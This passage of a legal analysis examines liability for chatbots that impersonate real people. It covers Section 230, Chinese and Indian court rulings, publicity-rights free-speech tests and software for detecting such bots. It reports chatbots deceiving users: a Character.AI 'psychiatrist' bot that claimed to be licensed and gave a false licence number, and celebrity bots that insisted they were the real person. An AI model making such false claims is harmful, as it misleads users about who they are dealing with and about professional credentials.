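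The judges first decided that "any law" could include state law. They rejected the argument that varying state rules would hold back online business, because property rights can also help markets to work. They then consulted dictionaries to decide whether publicity rights count as intellectual property. Most of the dictionaries included the right of publicity explicitly or by implication, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Third Circuit Finds No Section 230 Immunity*. The ruling concerned Pennsylvania's statute, which protects the commercial value of a name or likeness. A private person's claim for hurt feelings looks less like property, so a court might not extend *Hepp* to it.

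The split affects where Reyes should sue. In a federal court in California, Section 230 would probably protect the platform from a state publicity claim over the name and photograph that the fan uploaded. She would have to base her claim on the bot's replies and on the platform's own acts, such as putting her picture in an advertisement for the app. In Delaware, where Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, and many other technology companies are incorporated, she could also sue over the name and photograph. Neither court would apply the intellectual-property exception to a defamation claim. The NO FAKES Act would end the split for digital replicas, but not for text-only bots.

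Even if Section 230 does not bar the lawsuit, Reyes must still prove the publicity claim. Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, sued Meta in Delaware under Arkansas law over Facebook advertisements that falsely showed him endorsing cannabis products. The Arkansas statute exempts online services unless they know of a violation or are aware of facts that make it apparent. In *Huckabee v. Meta Platforms* (2026), which does not bind later courts, the Third Circuit revived his claim. The judges held that his fame, his long opposition to cannabis and earlier scams using other media figures were not enough to show that Meta should have known. But one advertisement also linked to a fake Fox News page, and this additional fact made his allegations plausible. They sent the case back to the trial judge to consider whether Meta had used his identity for its own commercial benefit.

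Goldman criticised the decision in *Scammy Ad Lawsuits Keep Vexing the Courts*. He asked how Facebook was supposed to know that a linked page was fake, and whether one bad link gave it knowledge about all the advertisements. He argued that lawyers can make similar allegations against almost any publisher of other people's content, and that companies cannot run self-service advertising if they must check facts outside the advertisement.

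His objection is weaker when a bot copies someone famous. The platform has the bot's name, picture and description, and knows whether it has a deal with the celebrity, so a bot called "Taylor Swift" from an anonymous account gives it good reason to suspect that she has not agreed. The bot of Jennifer Crecente, the murdered teenager, would have been much harder to recognise, because a moderator who had never heard of her would see an ordinary name and a photograph. A rule based on what the platform should have known would therefore protect celebrities earlier than private people, who would usually have to complain first.

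### The "AI companion" case in Beijing

The closest precedent for an impersonation bot is a Beijing Internet Court case, which the court describes in its *Top Ten Typical Cases in Five Categories*. A Shanghai company ran a bookkeeping app with an "AI companion". Users gave the companion a name and profile picture and chose its relationship to them, such as boyfriend, brother or mother. Many chose a celebrity who had not consented, whom the court identifies only by his surname, He.

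Users supplied his name and uploaded many photographs of him, but the company's software did much of the other work of creating and promoting the character. A clustering algorithm grouped the companions that users had made of him under his identity, and a recommendation algorithm introduced the character to other users. Through the company's "training" system, users uploaded phrases, pictures and animated images that suited the character, and some users reviewed the submissions. The company's software then screened and sorted them into a collection. During a chat, the app chose from this collection according to the topic and the character's personality, so that users would feel they were really talking to him.

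He sued for violations of his rights to his name and likeness and of his general personality rights, and asked for an apology and compensation. The company replied that users had created the characters, uploaded the pictures and done the training, while it had only supplied the technology. Its user agreement forbade users to infringe other people's rights, and it had deleted the companions with his name and picture after he complained.

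The court rejected these defences. The company could not claim to be neutral, as one that only passes on other people's material can, because it had built its own purposes into the rules and algorithms that determined how the companion worked. The judges therefore treated it as a content provider. Yu (2022) summarises the reasoning in *SPC Releases Typical Cases on Protection of Personality Rights*, saying that the app's design encouraged and organised users' uploads.

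The judges also reasoned that an app developer is more likely than an ordinary user to be able to get a celebrity's consent to commercial use, so treating the developer as a mere technical supplier would leave people poorly protected. This is a good reason to make platforms liable even when users start the infringement. Although a teenage fan cannot realistically negotiate a licence with a singer, a company can do so if it profits from thousands of chats with a copy of her.

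Quick deletion did not help the company because it had done more than host content. The same court had earlier cleared a rival app in a dispute over a 13-second video commemorating the Wenchuan earthquake, because that app had only provided storage space. A user had posted a copy of the video there, and the app deleted it after receiving a valid notice.

The judges looked beyond the separate uses of He's name and photographs and held that the companion as a whole used his personality. Chinese law protects specific rights, such as those to a name and a likeness, and a general right based on personal freedom and dignity, which can fill gaps that the specific rights leave. The general right could apply to a bot that copies someone's manner and life story in text, which most of the new digital-replica laws do not cover.

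The court ordered the company to apologise and pay 203,000 yuan (about $29,000) for He's economic loss, expenses and mental distress. The company withdrew its appeal, so the judgment is final. In April 2022 China's Supreme People's Court named the case one of nine model cases on personality rights. Such cases do not formally bind lower courts, but judges use them as guidance.

The bookkeeping app had a better argument for neutrality than a modern platform has, because users uploaded much of what the companion sent, whereas on Character.AI or JanitorAI a model writes new replies. A Chinese court that held the app liable for selecting users' lines would have little reason to excuse a company for generating them. In California, the app might have won on the same facts, because grouping and recommending users' material looks like the neutral promotion that Seeborg protected in *Suddeth*, and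 Section 230 could have blocked He's publicity claim under *CCBill*.

The Beijing judges did not explain how much weight they gave to each feature of the app. A smaller site that lets users create private companions, recommends none of them and runs no training system could argue that it organised nothing. The strongest argument against that site would be that its own model still generates what the character says.

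### The Delhi High Court's interim orders

Indian judges have acted faster but explained less. In *Jaikishan Kakubhai Saraf v. The Peppy Store* (2024), the Bollywood actor Jackie Shroff sued a long list of defendants, including poster shops, YouTubers, a restaurant and the company behind a chatbot that answered as him. In the Delhi High Court's interim decision, Justice Sanjeev Narula dealt with the chatbot in three sentences. He found that users could chat with it, that it responded as Shroff would, and that it violated his personality rights on a prima facie view, meaning a first impression of the evidence. The order barred the company from commercially using an unlicensed chatbot with attributes of Shroff's persona until the next hearing.

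In different passages, the judgment describes the company as having hosted the bot, having allegedly created it, and running a platform that hosted it. The judge did not need to choose between these descriptions because he was stopping a use, not yet deciding who should pay for it.

Narula was more careful with a YouTuber who had added a gold chain, sunglasses and the words "Thug Life" to clips of Shroff's interviews. Shroff's lawyers called the video, which had 1.3 million views, derogatory. Narula thought it might be a tribute, worried that an order could discourage free expression, and wanted to hear from the YouTuber first. He didn't give the chatbot company that chance, although a creator might also have meant the bot as a joke or a tribute.

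The actress Sonakshi Sinha sued Character Technologies and the operator of JanitorAI directly, over bots that she said imitated her and in many cases produced obscene material. In *Sonakshi Sinha v. Character Technologies Inc* (Delhi High Court, 20 March 2026), Justice Jyoti Singh took the prima facie view that the two platforms were exploiting Sinha's persona for commercial gain without her consent. She took the same view of the unidentified users, 14 sellers of clothes, jewellery and other goods, a company whose model talks as Sinha, and a shop that used her picture to sell saris.

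Singh made two orders. One barred the defendants from using Sinha's name, image, voice or likeness for "any commercial and/or personal gain", and specifically mentioned AI chatbots. That wording could cover a fan who earns nothing, which American publicity law often does not. The other order gave the platforms and sellers 36 hours from receiving it to take down links listed by defendant. These included three Character.AI chats and two JanitorAI pages, one with sexual tags in its web address.

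A list of pages makes compliance easy to check and limits the risk that a platform deletes lawful bots to be safe. But Sinha had to find each bot herself, and a creator can repost the same description at a new address. The general ban also covers new bots, but it does not specify how the platforms should find them or how quickly they should act.

Neither decision settles who is responsible for a bot. GoDaddy, which had registered some of the shops' web addresses, was the only defendant with a lawyer at Sinha's hearing. Singh had excused Sinha from warning the platforms and sellers, so nobody argued the platforms' case. Singh did not discuss who wrote the replies, whether the platforms knew about the bots, or India's legal protection for online intermediaries. Character.AI could still raise these points. Singh set the next hearing for 6 July.

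Both chatbot companies are American, and an interim order from Delhi has little direct force in an American court. But the Delhi court can still have material blocked in India. Sinha named two government departments in her suit so that the court could have internet providers do this if necessary, and in Shroff's case Narula had already ordered links to pornography and merchandise blocked. A platform that wants to keep its Indian users would probably rather delete five bots than risk being blocked.

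### Creator, platform or both?

Creators are easy to blame because they choose to make the copy. The fan who copies Reyes knows there is no permission and often writes the detail that makes the bot cruel. The bots of Garcia's son that joked about his death did so in their opening lines, which creators normally write. Making creators liable would discourage such copying and leave a neutral host free to publish users' work without checking every page.

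However, the creator usually controls less than the platform does. After publishing the bot, the fan may never look at it again, while it talks as Reyes to thousands of strangers. The platform can change the model's instructions, stop recommending the bot or delete it, and it receives the subscription money. Herrera (2026) argues in *Infringement Through Imitation* that platforms, not users, should be liable for copies of copyrighted characters because platforms generate, distribute and control them. Her argument applies only partly to publicity law. Disney can tell whether a bot copies Darth Vader by comparing the two, but a platform cannot tell from a bot alone whether the real person agreed to it.

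Automatic liability for every bot would therefore be harsh on platforms. Character.AI has more than 18 million bots, according to Pennsylvania's complaint against the company, which cites a statistics website. A company that owed damages for each unnoticed copy might stop letting users create characters. Liability that starts only once someone complains would be too lenient. The platform could recommend a Taylor Swift bot for months, earn money from it, and owe nothing as long as it deleted the bot when her lawyers wrote.

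Making each liable for its own part avoids most of these problems. The creator would answer for choosing the person and for anything the creator wrote or uploaded. The platform would answer for promoting the bot, and for the bot's replies once it knew, or had obvious reason to know, that the bot copied a real person without permission. It would have obvious reason to know if the bot's title was a celebrity's full name, but if the person was unknown, it would usually have reason to know only after a complaint.

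A claimant can sue the creator and the platform in one case. If the platform's terms make creators promise to respect other people's rights, the platform could then try to recover its losses from the creator. Such a claim is rarely worth the cost against a fan, but it would matter more against someone who ran a business selling access to celebrity bots.

*Bouck* concerned a tool that Meta both built and ran. If a platform instead rents its model from a supplier and sends Reyes's name to it, either company could say that the other wrote the reply. The platform is the better target, since it assembled the instructions, knows what the bot is for and can remove it. A supplier that processes text for thousands of customers may not know that one of them is running a Reyes bot.

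Suing the platform also depends on the company being solvent. Character.AI is bankrupt, and bankruptcy generally halts private lawsuits for money and puts the claimants among the other creditors. A state enforcing its laws can usually continue its case, which may matter in Pennsylvania.

### Does a "this is fiction" notice help?

Character.AI shows a notice in every chat telling users that they are not talking to a real person. A Pennsylvania lawsuit is testing how far such a notice protects the company. The state's medical licensing board sued on 1 May 2026 over a bot called "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry", chose Emilie and told it that he felt sad, empty, tired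 and unmotivated. The bot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

The chatbot Emilie claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and practised for seven years. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there and gave an invalid licence number. By mid-April users had had about 45,500 interactions with it. A user had created Emilie, but the state sued only Character.AI. Pennsylvania wants a court order stopping bots on the site from posing as licensed professionals, and Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* describes the suit as the first of its kind that a governor has announced.

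Emilie imitates a member of a profession, not a particular person, so the case is not about publicity rights. It is still relevant because Character.AI's defence would be the same for a bot of Reyes. According to the law firm Dechert, the company argues that its characters are fictional and meant for role-play, that every chat carries prominent notices, and that users who have read them cannot reasonably claim to have relied on what a character says.

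The argument fits Pennsylvania's law badly. The Medical Practice Act bans practising medicine, or offering to, without a licence, and the state need not show harm. Whether the investigator believed Emilie is therefore largely irrelevant. Character.AI's better argument is that a fictional doctor, like an actor in a hospital drama, does not practise medicine. But an actor does not ask viewers about their symptoms and offer them an appointment. The bot also contradicted the notice when the investigator asked directly about its licence, which is when a patient would most need a true answer.

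Warning notices helped OpenAI win a defamation case. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued the company after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person could have taken its output as stating actual facts. It also found that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors showed the company had not been careless.

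A notice could help a platform in the same way if Reyes sued for defamation or false endorsement, because both claims depend on what people were led to believe. It would help less if the bot kept insisting that it was really her, as some of Meta's celebrity bots did. ChatGPT's warnings, by contrast, applied to a general assistant that did not claim to be anyone. On a copy of Reyes, a small line of text under the chat would contradict a name, a photograph and a voice that all suggest the user is talking to her.

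A notice does very little against a publicity claim because it cannot replace Reyes's consent. It may even show that the company knew the bot was unofficial. Similarly, He won the Beijing case even though the users who set him as their companion in a bookkeeping app had typed in his name themselves and so knew they were not talking to him.

A New York bill, S7263A, would prevent chatbot operators from escaping liability under the bill by telling users that they are talking to a machine. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The state Senate passed the bill on 26 May 2026 and sent it to the Assembly. Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee have already passed laws restricting AI in mental health care. A bot that uses a real psychiatrist's name and photograph could lead to claims by both the doctor and the state, and the operator's notice that users are talking to a machine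 would have to work as a defence to both.

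## When does free speech protect an imitation of a real person?

A platform that has no consent and cannot rely on Section 230 can still argue that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects the bot. Without a free speech limit, publicity law would let people veto any novel, cartoon or biography in which they appear, so American courts weigh publicity rights against free speech. The US Supreme Court has done this only once, in 1977, when it let a human cannonball named Zacchini sue a television station that had broadcast his entire 15-second act. Lower courts have developed the rest of the law, giving films more freedom than merchandise that reproduces a famous person. A chatbot has something in common with both.

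### The Three Stooges T-shirts

The artist Gary Saderup sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges without permission from the company that owned the dead comedians' publicity rights. In *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001), the California Supreme Court accepted that the drawing was speech even though he sold it. Saderup still lost and had to pay his $75,000 profit and $150,000 in legal fees.

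The judges borrowed the idea of a "transformative" work from copyright law. Such a work adds enough creative material to become more than a likeness. Under this test, a court asks whether the celebrity is one of the "raw materials" of a new work or its "very sum and substance". The new material must express something other than the likeness, so skill in copying does not count. In close cases, judges can also ask whether the work's value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. If it does not, the publicity claim generally fails.

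Saderup drew well, but people bought his drawings because they showed the Stooges. The judges thought that free speech might protect Andy Warhol's silkscreens of Marilyn Monroe, because Warhol used her image to comment on celebrity itself. They also reasoned that a parody rarely takes sales from the person it mocks, since a fan who wants a portrait won't buy a caricature instead.

A bot that talks about a singer, for example by answering questions about her career or criticising her albums, adds facts and opinions to its use of her name, while a bot that talks as her is imitating her from its first word. Imitation alone does not rule out free speech protection, since actors speak as real people in biographical films. But an actor's lines are part of a larger story, and many bots offer only a chat with a star.

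Human impersonators are the closest older comparison to chatbot copies. In 1981 a federal court in New Jersey found that Elvis Presley's estate would probably win against the performer of *The Big El Show*. The court accepted that the show had some value as a record of what an Elvis concert was like, but found that its main purpose was to exploit Presley's commercial value. It quoted an authority who would allow occasional imitation for humour or criticism, but not the use of someone's valuable attributes "on a continuing basis". A companion bot available at any hour is also a continuing imitation.

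The California judges left open the possibility that a fan who made T-shirts of a recently dead rock musician as a non-profit tribute might deserve more protection than Saderup. The fan who made a free bot of Dana Reyes, the invented Los Angeles singer, could use that argument, but the platform selling subscriptions could not.

### Famous people as video-game characters

Video games resemble chatbots because the user controls what the famous person does. In 2006 a California appeals court protected a Sega game whose heroine, a 25th-century reporter, resembled the singer Kierin Kirby and had a name, Ulala, that sounded like Kirby's catchphrase, "ooh la la". Sega won because it had turned the singer into a new character.

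Activision lost to the rock band No Doubt in *No Doubt v. Activision Publishing, Inc.* (2011). The band had licensed its members' likenesses for the game *Band Hero*, and Activision had recorded their movements in a studio. About two weeks before the release, the members learned that players could make their avatars perform any song in the game, and could make the avatar of the lead singer, Gwen Stefani, sing in a man's voice. Activision argued that the unlikely songs, and venues that included outer space, made the avatars transformative. The appeals court disagreed because the avatars were exact copies of the band's members doing what had made the band famous, performing rock songs.

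In *Hart v. EA* (2013), the Third Circuit ruled two to one for Ryan Hart, a former Rutgers University quarterback. Electronic Arts' *NCAA Football* included an avatar with his looks, accessories and biographical details. The company also argued that users could change an athlete's appearance, but the majority feared that accepting this would let companies copy people blatantly and excuse themselves by adding an editing feature. It reasoned that small changes leave the athlete recognisable, while large ones produce someone else. It also refused to give the company credit for creative parts of the game that did not affect Hart's identity.

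Two months later, the Ninth Circuit reached the same result for another quarterback, Samuel Keller, in *In re NCAA Student-Athlete Name & Likeness Licensing Litigation* (2013). Electronic Arts had sent questionnaires to teams' equipment managers so it could copy players' habits. The court considered, among other factors, whether buyers mainly want a reproduction of the celebrity or the artist's own work.

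These rulings weaken a platform's argument that a bot is transformative because each user steers the conversation. If a user gets the Reyes bot to discuss tax law, it is still a copy of Reyes. If the user turns it into a dragon with another name, it no longer uses her identity, but that does not excuse the original bot. The platform has a better argument that the games showed people doing what made them famous, whereas Reyes is not famous for private chats with strangers. A court might see those chats as a new setting, like Ulala's, but the bot keeps Reyes's name and life, whereas Ulala was given new ones.

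A bot that gives only public facts is more likely to be protected. Another appeals court had protected a fantasy baseball game that used players' names and records, and the Third Circuit distinguished that case because Hart's avatar also recreated him. A text-only bot that writes as an athlete falls between the two cases because it does more than list statistics but doesn't depict the athlete's body.

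Both football rulings drew dissents. In Hart's case, Judge Ambro argued that courts should consider the whole game, and that the majority had penalised the company for realism, which the First Amendment protects in other true-to-life works. In Keller's case, Judge Thomas warned that the majority's reasoning endangered the use of historical figures in films and books. The majority denied this, citing its question about what buyers want. On that question, an elaborate political adventure in which a real senator appears for one scene would fare better than a bot that offers only the senator.

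### Films and biography

Judge Thomas's fear briefly came true in a California trial court. The actress Olivia de Havilland sued the television company FX over *Feud: Bette and Joan*, an eight-part drama about the rivalry between Bette Davis and Joan Crawford. Catherine Zeta-Jones played de Havilland for less than 17 of its 392 minutes, including in a fictional interview. An expert for de Havilland valued the use of her identity at between $1.38 million and $2.1 million. The trial judge let the case proceed, reasoning that the portrayal was not transformative because FX had tried to make it as realistic as possible.

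The appeals court reversed that decision in *De Havilland v. FX Networks, LLC* (2018). It observed that, under the trial judge's reasoning, a more accurate film would be more likely to break the law. It held that the First Amendment lets film-makers portray real people without buying their permission, and that fiction receives the same protection as fact. FX would also have won under the transformative-use test, because de Havilland's character took up about 4.2% of a series that people watched for its story and its stars.

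A platform might describe its bot as a drama for one person, similar to the invented interview in *Feud*, where a copy of de Havilland gives answers that she never gave. But the scriptwriters drew on her actual interviews and used the scene to introduce the series' theme, Hollywood's treatment of women, while a companion bot usually has no theme. The judges also noted that nothing in *Feud* suggested de Havilland had endorsed it, whereas a bot that insists it is the real person at least implies that that person is taking part.

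### A satirical politician

Parody of a politician has the best claim to protection. For example, a creator might write a long description of a serving senator's evasions and make a point about them with a bot of the senator that answers every question by thanking a campaign donor. In *Comedy III*, the California Supreme Court gave parody broad scope and told judges not to consider its quality.

But the model may not stay satirical. If a visitor asks about a vote and gets a sober, plausible answer, that reply is a plain imitation. In Herbold and colleagues' experiment, readers easily believed invented answers attributed to politicians. A court should therefore read the creator's instructions and a range of conversations, not just the funniest screenshot. Satire also doesn't excuse a false statement of fact that readers would take seriously, so the senator might still have a defamation claim.

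### A historical figure in a classroom

A teacher needs no free-speech defence for a chatbot of Julius Caesar, because nobody can bring a publicity claim over him. The heirs of a union leader who died in 1990 might have a claim in California if the leader's identity had commercial value at death. But a history teacher who loads the leader's speeches into a bot of him and has pupils question it about a strike has a strong defence. The subject is of public interest, and the bot's value comes from the lesson, since pupils use it because the teacher told them to.

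Invented dialogue would not defeat the defence. In a 1979 case about a fictionalised television film of the actor Rudolph Valentino's life, California's chief justice wrote that truthful and fictional accounts have equal constitutional standing, and a majority of the court endorsed her principles. Realism need not defeat the defence either. The law firm Fenwick reported in *California Superior Court Finds Use of Likeness of Former Panamanian Dictator* that a trial court found a video game's use of Manuel Noriega transformative. If the union leader's bot gets the strike wrong, it teaches badly, but the errors alone do not violate publicity rights. The same bot on a companion site, without the speeches or the task, would have a much weaker defence against the heirs' claim.

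### A flirting celebrity and the "parody" label

Meta's rules banned "direct impersonation", but its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that celebrity characters were acceptable if the company had labelled them as parodies. Some of the bots Reuters found had no such label. Meta deleted about a dozen bots, both labelled and unlabelled, shortly before Reuters published its article, and Stone declined to comment on the removals.

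Labelling a bot a parody does not make it one. One of the "parody" Taylor Swift bots suggested to a test user that they write a love story about him and "a certain blonde singer". This is a joke of sorts on the title of Swift's hit "Love Story", but it makes no point about her. The Swift bots also invited the user to her Nashville home and her tour bus. They offered an imitation of her company, which people wanted because of who she is. Mark Lemley similarly doubted that the bots counted as new work, because they simply used the stars' images.

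A label, like Character.AI's notices, mainly prevents confusion, but publicity law addresses a different harm. In Keller's case, Electronic Arts asked the Ninth Circuit to borrow a more lenient test from trademark law, under which an artistic work is usually protected unless it explicitly misleads people about its source. The judges refused because "the right of publicity protects the celebrity, not the consumer".

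The best defence of a flirting bot is that it is fan fiction. People write romances about singers, and the California Supreme Court recognised that celebrities' images can be an important means of self-expression. A creator who had written an elaborate plot, with other characters and an original setting, might persuade a court. Meta would find it harder to defend a bot whose main attraction was Swift's name, particularly since celebrities can sell companions of their own, as Kendall Jenner did.

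### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

All these tests depend on a bot's replies being speech, but a federal judge in Florida left that question open on 21 May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, and the companies asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence. They argued that users have a First Amendment right to receive a chatbot's words. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that the Character A.I. LLM's output is speech" at that stage.

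Conway declined to decide whether the output was speech. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025), the companies had compared their characters to those in video games, through which human authors speak to players, but she was not convinced that a chatbot communicates in a similar way. Melodi Dinçer, whose organisation helped bring the lawsuit, overstated the order in *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) by describing it as a decision that the chatbots fall outside the First Amendment because the mathematics behind them has no intent to express a message.

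Law professor Eric Goldman criticised the order in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argued that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the real question is who is speaking. He thought the companies had encouraged the confusion by relying on listeners' rights instead of their own right to publish. He also criticised Conway for drawing on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's remarks about AI in a separate Supreme Court opinion, which is not binding law. He faulted her, too, for not discussing an Illinois ruling that had rejected similar addiction claims over the game platform Roblox on free-speech grounds.

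The free-speech group FIRE called Conway's analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) supported an immediate appeal, arguing that first rulings on a new medium have lasting effects. A critique published by the think tank AEI warned that companies would hold back from developing generative AI if courts decided chatbot output was not speech.

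The parties settled before the case produced a binding answer. Goldman has the stronger argument about words, but winning it would not make an impersonation bot lawful, since Saderup lost even though his T-shirts were speech. If a court decided that a model's replies are not speech, the platform would lose its main constitutional defence for them, but the description and greeting that a human creator wrote would still be speech.

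Another part of the order could matter more to people whom bots copy. Conway let Garcia pursue a claim under Florida's consumer-protection law, based partly on the allegation that the company promoted characters that insist they are real people. Goldman objected that a character's lines are content, not marketing. If other courts followed Conway, a platform could be liable to its users for a bot's claim to be Taylor Swift, even if Swift didn't sue.

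### The Delhi High Court's three categories

Indian judges have generally granted celebrities broad interim orders, but in August 2026 Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani of the Delhi High Court took a narrower approach. Alakh Pandey, an educator who founded the company Physics Wallah, had sued online platforms over uses of his identity. Nupur Thapliyal reported in *Personality Rights Can't Extinguish Caricature, Lampooning Or Parody* (2026) that the judge thought the personality rights Pandey claimed might be "over broad". He did not want people to use them to suppress information about wrongdoing, or to wipe out caricature, lampooning and parody that did not commercially exploit someone.

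He therefore protected Pandey, for now, against only three kinds of material: sexually vulgar portrayals, unlicensed content that made money from his personality, and impersonation. He ordered platforms to take down the listed pages and disclose who was behind them. A flirting bot could fall within all three categories. Because impersonation is a separate category, a bot that claimed to be Pandey could fall within it even if nobody made money from it.

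The judge's caution gives less protection than California law to satirists who sell their work. He wanted to protect parody particularly where it was not commercial exploitation, whereas California protects a transformative parody whether or not the artist sells it. He also made the order without hearing the other side, so creators who lost a page would have to persuade him afterwards that it was satire. Still, his order is narrower than the one Sonakshi Sinha won in March, which covered any "commercial and/or personal gain" from her persona.

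### How broad should the right be?

People who favour strong identity rights argue that a performer may spend years building a reputation, and a copy can take some of the income without any of the effort. The Ninth Circuit accepted that reasoning for Keller's years of playing football. Supporters also argue from dignity and safety. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who heads the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, told Reuters that a companion chatbot claiming to be a real star could encourage obsessive fans, at a time when stalkers already threaten performers.

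On the other side, the law professor Michael Madow, whom the California Supreme Court quoted at length, argued that people use celebrities to talk about their own values and hopes. A star who controls every portrayal can suppress the irreverent ones. In de Havilland's case, 22 professors of constitutional and intellectual property law, represented by Jennifer Rothman and Eugene Volokh, expressed "serious reservations" about the transformative-use test, pointing out that the trial judge had used it to devalue realistic works of history and biography. Goldman worries that if liability is easy to allege, platforms will restrict lawful material along with unlawful material. This is also the main objection to the NO FAKES Act.

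The two sides disagree less about impersonation bots than about films. The professors were defending a drama that informed viewers about Hollywood, and few of their arguments apply to a bot that offers a stranger a date with Taylor Swift. A rule limited to products that mainly substitute for a real person would not threaten journalists and novelists, as a rule covering every mention or portrayal would. It would also leave room for satirical imitations of a senator and classroom imitations of a union leader.

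The California test has a gap that neither side's main argument addresses. In *Comedy III*, the court called the right of publicity essentially economic and said that a claim generally fails if the work's value does not come from the person's fame. Jennifer Crecente, the murdered teenager whose name and yearbook photo appeared on a Character.AI bot, was not famous. Applied literally, the test would protect a bot that copied her more than one that copied Taylor Swift, although nobody was using the Crecente bot to say anything. Her father objected on grounds of dignity, which the test does not consider.

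## Can software tell that a chatbot is imitating a real person?

To recognise an impersonation bot, software has to establish that the bot depicts a real person, which person it is, and that the person has not given permission. The bot's name, picture, description and replies can show whom it depicts but not whether that person gave permission, because a singer's official bot and a fan's unauthorised copy may have the same name, photograph and manner. A platform can check a bot against its own licences, but a missing licence doesn't prove that the bot is unauthorised, since the account may belong to the singer's manager. For a bot of Dana Reyes, the invented Los Angeles singer, software can report at most that it depicts her, and somebody then has to ask her about permission or ask the creator for proof.

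### Matching names

The simplest check compares a bot's name with a list. It costs almost nothing to run and catches the many creators who don't try to hide whom they are copying, but a small spelling change can defeat it. After Character.AI deleted its Harry Potter and Game of Thrones bots, TechRadar's *Why your favorite fictional AI friends are vanishing from Character.AI* reported that the exact names had mostly gone but "Harold Putter" and "Dany Dragonlady" remained. Software can allow for misspellings, but it then flags more legitimate names.

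A list also misses people who are not on it, and a platform has no reason to list most private people before they complain. Futurism's *Insult to Injury* reports that the bots of Sewell Setzer, the Florida teenager who died by suicide, used variations of his name and each came from a different user. In his case, Character.AI could have listed the name, because his mother was already suing the company. The typical false alarm is a shared name, as when a bot of a plumber called Chris Evans is flagged as a bot of the actor.

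Entity linking reduces that problem by using the surrounding text to decide which person or character with a given name the bot depicts. Lee and Joseph applied a version of this to the opening greetings of Character.AI bots, reasoning that names which often appear in the same greeting probably belong to the same band, team or story. Software grouped such names, three language models proposed where each group came from, and one of the researchers checked the results. The method assigned 6,179 names to 547 fandoms, meaning the fan communities of particular stories, bands, teams or celebrities.

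Two people read 150 greetings to test the software. When a greeting contained a full name or at least two linked names, the readers always thought the bot belonged to a fandom, and they chose the same one as the software 92% of the time. When the only clue was a single one-word name, they saw a fandom in 65% of cases. They also saw one in half of the greetings where the software had found nothing. If any linked name counts, 54% of the greetings involved a fandom, but the share falls to about 26% if only the reliable combinations count.

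Lee and Joseph ignored names that appeared in 25 or fewer greetings, which excludes nearly every private person. An encyclopaedia also omits most private people, but it gives dates of death, so a platform could use it to exclude Julius Caesar and other figures from the distant past, who would otherwise often cause false alarms.

### Matching faces

Face-matching software converts the face in a picture into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for known people. It can catch a creator who gives the bot a different name but uses the real person's press photo. It misses bots that have a cartoon or no picture, and people whose faces are not in the collection it searches. Even a correct match does not prove that the bot is imitating the person pictured. For example, a creator who illustrates an invented detective with an actor's photograph has used the actor's face, but the bot does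 not claim to be the actor.

Lookalikes become a bigger problem as the collection grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. If it compares each picture with 10,000 celebrities, about 1% of the pictures of unknown people will match a celebrity. Adding private people to the collection would produce more false matches, and the platform would have to store the faces of people who had never agreed to that either.

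A reverse image search looks for copies of a picture, so it doesn't require a database of faces. It might have identified the yearbook photo used for the chatbot of Jennifer Crecente, a murdered Texas teenager, if a news report had already published the photo with her name.

### Reading the description and the replies

A language model can read a bot's description and recognise someone from a nickname or a list of achievements. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 2,468 Character.AI bots by fandom, gender, age and other traits, and compared its labels with human ones for 149 of them. Character.AI requires only a name and a greeting for a bot, so the model often has little to read. It also cannot recognise a private person it knows nothing about.

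Detection software's typical false alarm is fan fiction. One bot in Kieserman and colleagues' data, with 25 million interactions, presents the K-pop singer Jungkook as a chief executive and the user as his assistant. It depicts a real singer, even though the job is invented. A bot that plays Jungkook's imaginary bodyguard might mention him just as often without depicting him, so a model that reacts to the name would flag both.

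Testers can also talk to the bot. This is most useful to researchers, regulators and people who suspect that someone has copied them, because they cannot see everything the platform sends to the model. Testers for the campaign group ParentsTogether Action (2025) chatted with bots of the actor Timothée Chalamet and the American football player Patrick Mahomes. One tester, posing as a 15-year-old, told the Mahomes bot that his mother said it was an AI. Messages like this show whether a bot insists that it is the real person, which its description may not reveal.

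A few chats cover only a small part of what a bot might write, so testers can easily miss an imitation that appears later. Leading questions cause false alarms. A model playing an invented singer may say yes when asked if she is Dana Reyes, to keep the scene going, so it is safer to ask where she grew up or what her first record was.

### Can writing style identify the person?

Authorship verification is a forensic technique for deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. The software compares habits such as punctuation, favourite phrases and the use of small words like "of" and "but". To test a bot this way, an investigator would first need to suspect which person it is imitating, then compare its replies with that person's writing.

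Language models imitate ordinary writers poorly, as judged by a verification model. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six models three product reviews by one Amazon customer and asked for a review of a different kind of product in the same style. They did this for the 100 customers whose style varied least and collected 2,400 imitations. The verification model attributed 32.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's reviews to the customer being imitated, compared with 2.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's, 1.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's, and none of those by DeepSeek 3.2 or two versions of GPT-5.2.

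Much of Gemini's lead came from copying. With the simpler of two prompts, its reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the examples, while the customers' own reviews shared only 58 with them. Telling it not to copy made little difference. The six models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

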